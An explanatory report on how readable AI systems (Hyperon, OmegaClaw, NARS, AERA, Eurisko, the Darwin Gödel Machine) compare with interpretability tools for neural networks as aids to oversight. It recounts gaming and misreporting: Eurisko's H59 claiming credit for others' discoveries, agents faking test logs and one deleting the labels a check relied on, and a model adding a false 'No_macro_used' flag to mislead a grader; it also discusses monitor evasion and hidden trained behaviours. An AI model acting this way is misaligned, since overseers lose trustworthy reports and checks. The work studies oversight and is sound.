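The first line defines a speed limit of 10. When the second line runs, it adds a definition of 50 to the program's own store, which MeTTa calls `&self`, without overwriting the first. A query for the speed limit then returns both 10 and 50, unless something removes one of them. Both lines are readable, but a reviewer who found only the first would wrongly conclude that 10 was the only value.

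Inference rules can be expressions too, so a program can change the rules it reasons with. The 2012 editorial on self-programming put such changes at its third and highest level.

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, argues that a shared graph lets different methods help each other when one gets stuck. For example, if a logic engine can't solve a problem, an evolutionary search might find a program that does. The program would go into the same graph, where the logic engine could reason about it. Evolved programs can be impossible to follow, so a reviewer would benefit from knowing whether a person, a proof or a search produced a given expression.

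The graph may not contain all of a system's goals either. Goertzel and colleagues intend Hyperon to pursue both goals that it represents explicitly and goals that "arise implicitly due to its self-organizing dynamics". A reviewer could not look up an implicit goal in the graph and would have to infer it from what the system does.

### What stays opaque when a network joins in

OmegaClaw, a software agent built on Hyperon, combines a readable store with a neural network. According to the developer guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, the agent's control loop is about 200 lines of MeTTa, which anyone can inspect and modify. A large language model selects the agent's skills and directs two logic engines. One uses the logic of NARS, and the other uses Probabilistic Logic Networks, a method from the OpenCog project.

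A reviewer can read the loop, the stored beliefs, the steps of a logical derivation and the agent's exchanges with the language model, but can't see why the model gave a particular reply. ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw-Core*, the project's description of its code, lists Anthropic as the default supplier of the model. The weights of a commercial model like that are kept on the supplier's computers, so OmegaClaw's users can't examine them even with specialised tools.

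Hyperon's developers also want to bring neural networks into the knowledge store. According to Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, a third-party summary, one method would encode a network's weights in the graph. Other parts of the system could then access the weights directly, but people would find them no easier to read than the 576 connections in Hinton's family network.

The language model also affects the part that people can read, because it supplies many of the premises. *AGI-26 Q&A Adversarial Prep Deck* (Botnick, 2026) gives the clearest account of this. It is a set of notes that an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick generated for defending the design at a conference. Botnick concedes that the starting truth values are educated guesses by the language model, from which the logic engine calculates conclusions with fixed formulas. Botnick compares this to a spreadsheet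 with inputs typed in by hand.

In NARS, a confidence of 0.9 stands for nine units of evidence. If a language model makes up that number, the nine observations never happened. If the model enters the same guess twice, the two entries could get different stamps. The revision rule would then treat them as separate evidence and raise the confidence to 18/19, or about 0.95. Every step would look correct in the log, so to catch the error a reviewer would have to trace the premises back to a source outside the language model.

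### Hyperon's results and plans

The ASI Alliance, a group that includes SingularityNET, released the first alpha version of Hyperon on 13 November 2025. In the announcement, Goertzel called the new graph store and the MeTTa language "extremely fast and scalable" and added that there was still work to do. The announcement included no measurements.

According to Botnick's notes from April 2026, the largest reasoning problem the agent had validated was a network of nine nodes and eight links, on which it answered all five test questions correctly. The logic engine ran out of time once a single step involved 48 or more if-then relations, so the limit recommended in the notes is about 30 beliefs at each level. No test went beyond 80 beliefs. People can check networks of this size by hand, but constructivist designers envision far larger systems.

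The notes also report that nobody had removed the logic engine or the memory in a controlled test to see how much worse the agent became. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of OmegaClaw's ability comes from the readable part and how much from the language model. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls the agent's symbolic layer "thin but real".

In the same essay, Goertzel describes Botnick working on its own honesty. A colleague asked Botnick to audit seven of its beliefs about itself. The audit missed inflated beliefs that a second colleague then exposed. Botnick said there were five of these in one message and two in another. After discussing self-deception with Goertzel, it wrote modules to look for contradictions between parts of its memory.

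The agent told Goertzel that the new modules were not yet "running in my continuous loop", although the essay's subtitle says that it "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly". The agent wrote code meant for itself, but the episode doesn't show that the code changed its behaviour. A readable control loop is useful here because a person can check whether it calls the new modules by reading 200 lines of code, instead of taking the agent's word for it.

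The ASI Alliance warns users that OmegaClaw may, depending on its permissions, "modify its own skills, memory, and operational logic at runtime". If those permissions extend to the logic engine, the agent could change the formulas too.

Goertzel wants groups of OmegaClaw agents to help build their own successors. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, which he wrote after the AGI-26 conference in 2026, proposes adding one new mechanism at a time and comparing the result with the previous version under the same conditions. A new mechanism would first run alongside the old one without controlling anything. This would help an overseer, since each comparison would involve a single known change. Goertzel says his team was already trying out preliminary versions but did not yet have the set of tests the method requires. He calls the expected cycle of self-improvement a hypothesis.

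### What each system can rewrite

A reviewer who has studied AERA's executive or the inference rules of NARS can rely on that knowledge however much the system learns. With Hyperon, the reviewer may have to study the reasoning rules again after every change, unless the developers protect those rules. GOLEM, a separate design by Goertzel, is meant to protect a system's goals in particular.

| System | What is explicit | What the system can rewrite | What is fixed |
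|---|---|---|---|
| AERA | Causal models, goals, records of its own operation | Causal models, which it adds and deletes | The executive and the designers' drives |
| NARS | Beliefs and goals with their truth values, and a limited list of the inputs behind each | Beliefs, concepts, derived goals and priorities | Inference rules, truth-value formulas and the method of choosing tasks |
| Hyperon | Facts, rules and programs in the graph, but not the reasoning inside neural parts | Any of these expressions, including rules of inference | The basic operations of the graph store and the MeTTa interpreter, plus anything the developers protect |

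## What Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine did when they rewrote themselves

Hyperon's design lets a program rewrite its own rules of inference, but its developers have published little about what happens when one does. Fuller records exist for two other self-programming systems: Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived in 1976 and described in 1983, and the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025. Both made useful changes that people could read, but each also made a change that raised a score without improving what the designers wanted it to measure. Researchers call this failure objective hacking.

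### Units, slots and worth

Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored elementary mathematics by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which changes to try. Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM's apparent promise "was not borne out". According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, AM stalled because it couldn't discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Eurisko was Lenat's attempt to fix this by letting the program study and change its heuristics.

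Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), explains that the program stores every concept as a unit, a list of named slots that takes up about half a page. Numbers, weapons, heuristics and the program's users all have units, and so does each type of slot. Lenat's design notes, which survive in an archive of old Stanford computer files, SAILDART (1981), sum up the philosophy as "leave everything explicit". This is part of the unit for a weapon in a war game:

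```
Name: EnergyGun
IsA: DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType
Worth: 100       (at first 500)
MyWorth: 400     (at first 500)
MyCreator: DLenat
```

Worth runs from 0 to 1,000 and measures how useful energy guns are on a ship. MyWorth measures how useful the unit itself has been to Eurisko. Worth fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless.

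Eurisko inferred from this decline that a weapon that can't hit anything at one range is probably not worth buying in large numbers. Lenat considered this rule sound but pointed out that range was not the main problem with energy guns. Someone who read the rule as an explanation of the low score would therefore have misunderstood why Eurisko's ships had lost.

The program's main loop was also a unit. It chose something to work on, worked on it and reviewed the result, first for a broad topic such as games, then for a task within that topic, then for a single heuristic. Because the loop was explicit, a user could ask why a function was running and how long it usually took. Eurisko could also detect when it might run forever.

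Lenat originally made the loop explicit so that Eurisko could improve it. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", and he blamed the program's poor understanding of programming and of learning. Eurisko could read and explain its control code, but that was evidently not enough for it to rewrite the code safely.

When a user interrupted Eurisko, the program added the request to its task list with a very high priority but did not treat it as a command. It responded quickly only because it had rules for being courteous. Since Eurisko could change its rules, it could in principle have become less responsive, though Lenat reports no case of this.

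### Short pieces and useful changes

At first, each of Eurisko's heuristics had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, and either could contain more than a page of Lisp. When Eurisko changed this code, the results were almost always useless. Lenat's team gradually divided the code among dozens of specialised slots, such as one for what a heuristic prints when it finishes. The average entry shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same kinds of change began to produce valid heuristics.

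This supports Thórisson's argument that a self-programming system needs small components it can analyse. It also suggests that a system can be both readable and able to modify itself, at least up to a point. A slot with three lines of code and a known purpose is easier for a person to check and for a program to change without breaking it.

Eurisko did worse with ordinary Lisp code. It discovered that EQ, a fast test of whether two items are the same object, is a special case of EQUAL, a slower test of whether they have the same content. It then tried replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. A few replacements made it faster, but most introduced bugs. It also worked out which items Lisp treats as basic, and it could destroy the environment it was running in by overwriting parts of them. Lenat wrote that this was hard to prevent once the program could do it.

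One person could easily have kept up with the useful changes Eurisko made to its own methods during its mathematics run. It started with about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours it considered 1,000 more and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who inspected them later agreed. The 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot. That makes 18 useful changes to the program's own methods, or about one every 28 hours.

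One of the new heuristics was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function if the program would need it even once. Eurisko derived it after finding that multiplying numbers was quick but listing all the factorisations of a number was slow. Lenat was disappointed that Eurisko found none of the powerful heuristics he had hoped for in set theory or number theory. He thought this might be because so many mathematicians had already explored those fields.

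### Loopholes in the fleet game

Eurisko became famous for designing fleets for *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game with more than 100 pages of rules. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on spaceships. Lenat's team described the game in 146 new units, and Eurisko simulated battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes each. After a battle it compared the two fleets, proposed general rules that would favour the winning design, and tested those rules on old battles and new fleets.

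Most players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the American national tournament in 1981, and won again with a different fleet in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

Some of Eurisko's best ideas exploited oddities in those rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit left 100 on board.

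Another idea came from a simulation in which a tiny lifeboat survived because nothing could hit it. In the 1981 final, Lenat told his opponent that if Eurisko began to lose, he would leave such a ship alone at the front, withdraw and repair the rest of the fleet, and in effect start the battle again. The opponent surrendered, and the organisers later banned repairs.

Lenat acknowledged that these were loopholes rather than insights into naval warfare, but he didn't mind, because he wanted to win the tournament. If he had wanted advice on building a real navy, the same designs would have been objective hacking. A reader who knew the game could see at once why a ship needing 99 people carried 101, but would have to know what Lenat wanted to judge whether this was clever or a failure.

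Lenat also did much of the work himself. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. By 1983, Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours on the game, which implies roughly 100 reviews. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40 per cent. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that the program's success depended heavily on a user who judged its output and removed unproductive rules. Eurisko is therefore evidence that its author could supervise it by reading its rules every day, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened without him.

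### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they couldn't tell from reading it what made it so good. They worked it out only by watching it run. Whenever Eurisko made a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so collected credit for other rules' work.

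H59 was readable, and its reviewers had written the program it belonged to, but they didn't immediately understand what the rule was doing when they read it. To understand why it succeeded, a reader probably also had to consider how Eurisko converted credit for discoveries into worth. The rule also falsified the record of where ideas came from, which a reviewer would normally use to trace a bad conjecture to its source.

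Lenat found this kind of cheating "particularly difficult to prevent". The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have changed any safeguard he added there. Reading and monitoring had revealed the problem, but to fix it he eventually limited what the program could rewrite, creating a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

A second incident ended well by chance. During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", a heuristic appeared to the effect that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. One of the first heuristics Eurisko deleted was this one. Anyone who read it would have understood the danger immediately, but they would have had to read it before it ran.

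For four decades, other researchers had to rely on Lenat's account. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code of both programs in the SAILDART archive in November 2023. A password had protected Lenat's files there until his death. In the README for *EURISKO*, seveno4 reports that the program now runs on a modern version of its original Lisp system. Neither page reports an attempt to repeat the mathematics run or recreate H59. Either would be a good test of whether someone other than Lenat can understand what Eurisko writes.

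### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests changes instead of proving that they are improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple programming agent. It consisted of a small amount of Python code, a language model, and two tools, one for running commands and the other for viewing and editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and repeats the following cycle:

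1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent receives its proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. If it does well enough, it goes on to a larger set.
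5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because a later change may build on them. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. A version that always continued from its latest agent improved less, because one bad change made all the later changes harder.

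The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote only part of itself. Its agents could not change the language model's weights, the benchmark tests, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues noted in *Hyperagents* (2026) that the procedure that produces the instruction for each change was also fixed.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, which are real problems from Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the starting agent. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. That run's best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used to guide the search. Selecting the best of many candidates on a small test normally produces some gap like this, even if none of them cheats.

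The language model stayed the same while the agent rewrote itself, so all of the gain came from changes to readable code. The changes also helped when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer model, the starting agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the improved agent scored 59.5 per cent.

The individual changes are easy to follow. The starting agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file. Agent 24 in the SWE-bench run added a command that replaces a passage of text only if it occurs exactly once in the file. Many later agents built on this. Other agents began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. A run took about two weeks and produced roughly six agents a day, so a programmer could have read every change.

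Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in an isolated sandbox with strict time limits, monitored the changes, and found no malicious behaviour. But they warned that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code harder to understand, and that a benchmark that leaves out safety could make misaligned behaviour worse with each generation.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

The agents sometimes reported using tools they had not used. Sakana AI helped develop the system, and its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes an agent that wrote a fake log saying its code had passed tests it had never run. The log became part of the text the agent worked from, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

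Zhang and colleagues asked the system to solve this problem. They gave each agent three programming tasks and scored it from 0 to 2 on each, with the first point for not faking any tool use and the second for actually using tools throughout. The check relied on labels that the agent's own code attached to its records of real tool use. The researchers told the agents not to change these labels, and they hid the checking code while the agents were modifying themselves.

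Over 150 cycles, agent 96 reached an average of 1.67 out of 2.0, or 5 of the 6 available points, without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried different ways of dealing with false ones, such as deleting claims about tools that had never run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the labels that the check was meant to detect, and the underlying problem remained.

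Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code, but they give no figures for this comparison. Hiding the check therefore seems to have helped, which suggests a problem with trying to make self-modifying systems safe by keeping everything explicit. If the system can read the same files as its overseers, a check that is easy for people to inspect is also easier for the system to defeat.

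The edit looked harmless. A comment in the new code described it as a switch to a structured format, which is a routine change. A reviewer who understood Python but didn't know that the check needed the labels might well have approved it. H59 was a similar case, because reviewers could read the rule but also needed to understand how the program awarded credit.

Sakana AI says the traceable record of changes let the team catch the hacking quickly, and that preventing it will take more work. Both claims seem right. The archive showed which edit had produced the perfect score, and the team could discard that agent and return to an earlier one. But the record didn't stop agent 114 from making the edit or receiving the highest score in the run.

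The two cases are good evidence that experts can diagnose objective hacking in a small, readable system after it has happened. But these experts had designed the program or the check, and the scores showed them where to look: H59 had a worth of 999, and agent 114 had a perfect score. A hack that earned only an average score would have attracted less attention, and neither project tested whether its reviewers would find one.

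Both systems could edit code that handled the evidence behind the score. Lenat responded by protecting part of the code. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring much the same idea, an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

### What the successors changed

Later systems have mostly tried to find better changes or to judge them more reliably. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, address the risk of accepting a change that only appears to help because of chance. If a system tested 80 useless changes independently, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, it would have a 98 per cent chance of accepting at least one (1 − 0.95⁸⁰). Their method divides a single error budget among all the tests:

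α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ α

Here αᵢ is the risk allowed for test i, and α is the highest acceptable probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. With α = 0.05, the first test could have a risk of 0.025, the next 0.0125, and so on. But the system then needs more evidence to accept a change and will reject some real improvements.

The guarantee applies only to the measure the designers specify, so it wouldn't have stopped agent 114, whose score really was higher. Better statistics can confirm that a change raises the score, but not that the score still measures the right thing.

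*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) takes up this second problem. It argues that systems with a fixed evaluator are vulnerable to reward hacking, a broader term for the same kind of failure, and to biases in the evaluator. It proposes letting the evaluators evolve along with the agents. A new evaluator can take over only after a comparison with known correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator. This could correct a bad evaluator, but overseers would have to follow changes in the evaluators as well as in the agents, and the correct answers would need protection.

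Another approach is to keep the evaluation secret. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a system called AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. The case of agent 114 suggests that secrecy helps most when the agent also can't alter the records the evaluation relies on.

Scores have risen quickly. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised a small open model's Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent by changing only the code around the model. Their system makes more use of the archive: before deciding what to change, it can compare an agent's failures on several tasks, or two agents from different branches that attempted the same task.

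A human reviewer could use the same comparisons to find the cause of a fault, but the comparisons also complicate the history. When an agent learns from another branch, the family tree lists only one parent for the new agent. A reviewer who followed the tree from parent to child would miss part of the reason for the change unless the log also recorded which other agent the system had consulted.

*Hyperagents* gives a system the most freedom to rewrite itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues combined the part of the agent that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into a single editable program. On new test tasks, the system's accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted scientific papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent. This rise overstates how much better the system became at prediction, because the first agent scored 0 simply for giving its answers in the wrong format.

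The improved method of making changes also helped when the researchers transferred it to grading mathematics solutions. It produced an agent that scored 63 per cent within 50 cycles, whereas the original method had produced agents with a median score of 0.

Some of the agents' inventions could help with oversight, such as recording their scores over time and writing notes in plain English about what they had tried. In one note, an agent wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but "too harsh", and that generation 64 was more balanced. A reviewer could learn the apparent reason for a change much faster from such notes than from the code. However, the agents wrote the notes for their own use, and the experiments did not test whether the stated reasons were accurate.

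Partly for safety, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues didn't let the agents control their own evaluation or, in their main experiments, the selection of parents. They also kept the final test tasks away from the agents, though they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out gaming the scores used during the search. They released the logs, including every prompt, tool call and code change, so that others could audit them. But they warn that such systems could come to change "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret".

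## What can be read out of gradient-trained networks

People could read the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, but not the gradient-trained network behind them. Researchers have built tools for looking inside such networks, and the better these tools work, the smaller the advantage of a readable store. As of late 2026, they can often show which concepts a network is using as it processes a text, but they are much worse at showing what caused its behaviour.

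### Why weights have no labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces an activation, which is a long list of numbers. These numbers depend on the text and on the network's weights, which stay the same once training ends.

The obvious way to read a network, finding out what each neuron responds to, is difficult because a typical neuron has many apparently unrelated functions, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains. This is probably due to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has too few neurons for each concept to have its own.

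A small invented example shows how three concepts can share two neurons:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's current value by the matching number in that concept's row and adds the results. If a text is only about tax, the test gives about 1 for tax and about −0.5 for both cats and rain, so the network can tell which concept is present. But neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, and tax and rain are each spread over both neurons. The arrangement works only while few concepts are active. If all three are present at full strength, the neuron values cancel to zero.

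Features are spread across many more neurons in real models. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) notes that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons.

### Sparse feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation h from the model and rewrites it as a sum:

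h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a feature, a fixed pattern like one row of the table above, and each a is the strength of that feature. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so a few features from a very large dictionary describe any one activation. A person or another language model then looks at the texts in which a feature is strongest and labels the feature with a guess about what those texts have in common, such as "AI regulation".

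Researchers can check the sum by substituting it for the original activation and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may lose less, but the estimate suggests that what a dictionary leaves out can matter a lot.

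Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on this method. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. One of these is the linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that researchers fit to examples of a single concept. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking. Such a probe could run constantly on a working system, but it detects only the kind of fault its builders thought of.

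### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how they interact. To trace this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for its neurons with 30 million features. They then analysed one prompt at a time:

1. They recorded which features were active as the replacement processed the prompt.
2. They added "error nodes" for the differences between the replacement and the original, which nobody can interpret. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them.
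3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and removed the weak links.
4. They grouped related features by hand and tested the resulting graph by suppressing or replacing those features in the original model.

In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". Tracing these steps is close to reading a rule, and the intervention is good evidence that the model used the Texas step. The graph also contained a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

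However, each graph covers a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even their successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In about half of the poems they studied, they found features for a rhyming word before the model had started the line. The other poems might have involved no planning, or the replacement model might have lacked the features needed to show it. An overseer who looked for a harmful plan and found nothing would face the same uncertainty.

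### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, giving ĥ. Training reduces the average squared difference between the two, and the researchers report the result as a score:

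score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (variance of h)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that the method relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can directly mark a description right or wrong. A good score is therefore only indirect evidence that a description is right, and could instead mean, for example, that the two copies have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which makes a private code unlikely.

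A bigger problem is that the descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce it. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes or recurred across several tokens. The researchers could check claims about the text, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model believed or intended.

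Even so, the tool has helped find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, as if the user were secretly a foreign speaker. This led the team to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

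Another case resembles agent 114's misleading comment about its code. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable called `No_macro_used=True`. Nothing it wrote explained this, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader. A reviewer reading the script could have caught the false label, but not the apparent reason for it.

The team also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behaviour. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme, changed related words to match, and converted the edit back into numbers. Adding these numbers to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

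In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They collected examples of unexpected behaviour from models responding mostly to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from max and min to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

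An AI predictor then had to judge whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors were given only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three tools improved the predictions, and this held for two target models and three families of predictor.

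The natural language autoencoder's output almost always mentioned both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. By contrast, every causal model in AERA explicitly links a pattern to the one predicted to follow it, even if the prediction is wrong. Predictors in the experiment couldn't change the prompt, whereas a real overseer could run the edited version. The experiment is therefore a fair test of what the tools explain, but it understates what people can find out by testing edits themselves.

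Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "Jacobian lens", a tool that reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. In their tests, it found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier version did, though they present the results as preliminary.

### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this "chain of thought" without any special tool. The overseer can check it by comparing the model's answers with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning left out something that influenced the answer.

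*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends checking a model's written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that this method misses some cases and may be fragile. How often it fails depends on the model and the task. In an artificial test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without further instructions, it always gave one. When the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, so a monitor that relied on the model's words would have missed the cause every time.

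The method also seems to be getting weaker. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

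### Searching for hidden behaviour

Auditing experiments test whether an investigator can find something that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of those described here. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, trying to make them emotionally attached, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained in each behaviour with either sample conversations that showed it or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

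The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each investigation, it could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
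| A helper model that sets the first words of replies | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that gets the target to continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools use a helper model to try many different prompts and don't look inside the network. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. The hardest models had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training. Average success on them was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

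In one group, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI. Chat alone revealed it in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and an activation oracle in 14. But two of the methods that used a helper model found it in 15 runs without examining any activations.

Sometimes a tool supplied the right evidence but the investigator didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Eurisko's reviewers had a similar difficulty with H59.

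Auditors could probably exceed these success rates, because stronger agents might use the tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, three of four human teams found a model's hidden reward-hacking aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI investigators the same model, and those with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause of its misalignment more effectively than those without one.

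However, planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. Narrow training tends to leave a concentrated trace in a model's activations, whereas an aim that developed gradually might not. This could explain why the tools helped in some auditing experiments but not with the natural behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues studied. No experiment with AERA, NARS or Eurisko tested whether outsiders could find a hidden aim, so there is no comparable success rate for readable models.

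### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team then removed as much of the network as possible while keeping it accurate on that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same general ability.

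One circuit determines whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes the two types. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Freezing everything outside such circuits left performance on the tasks intact, while removing the circuits severely damaged it.

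A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, because more text lowers the average. For example, two opening brackets would give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Reading the circuit had let the researchers predict a mistake in a situation they had not yet tested, which an overseer needs to be able to do.

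*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result to single weights. It reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models.

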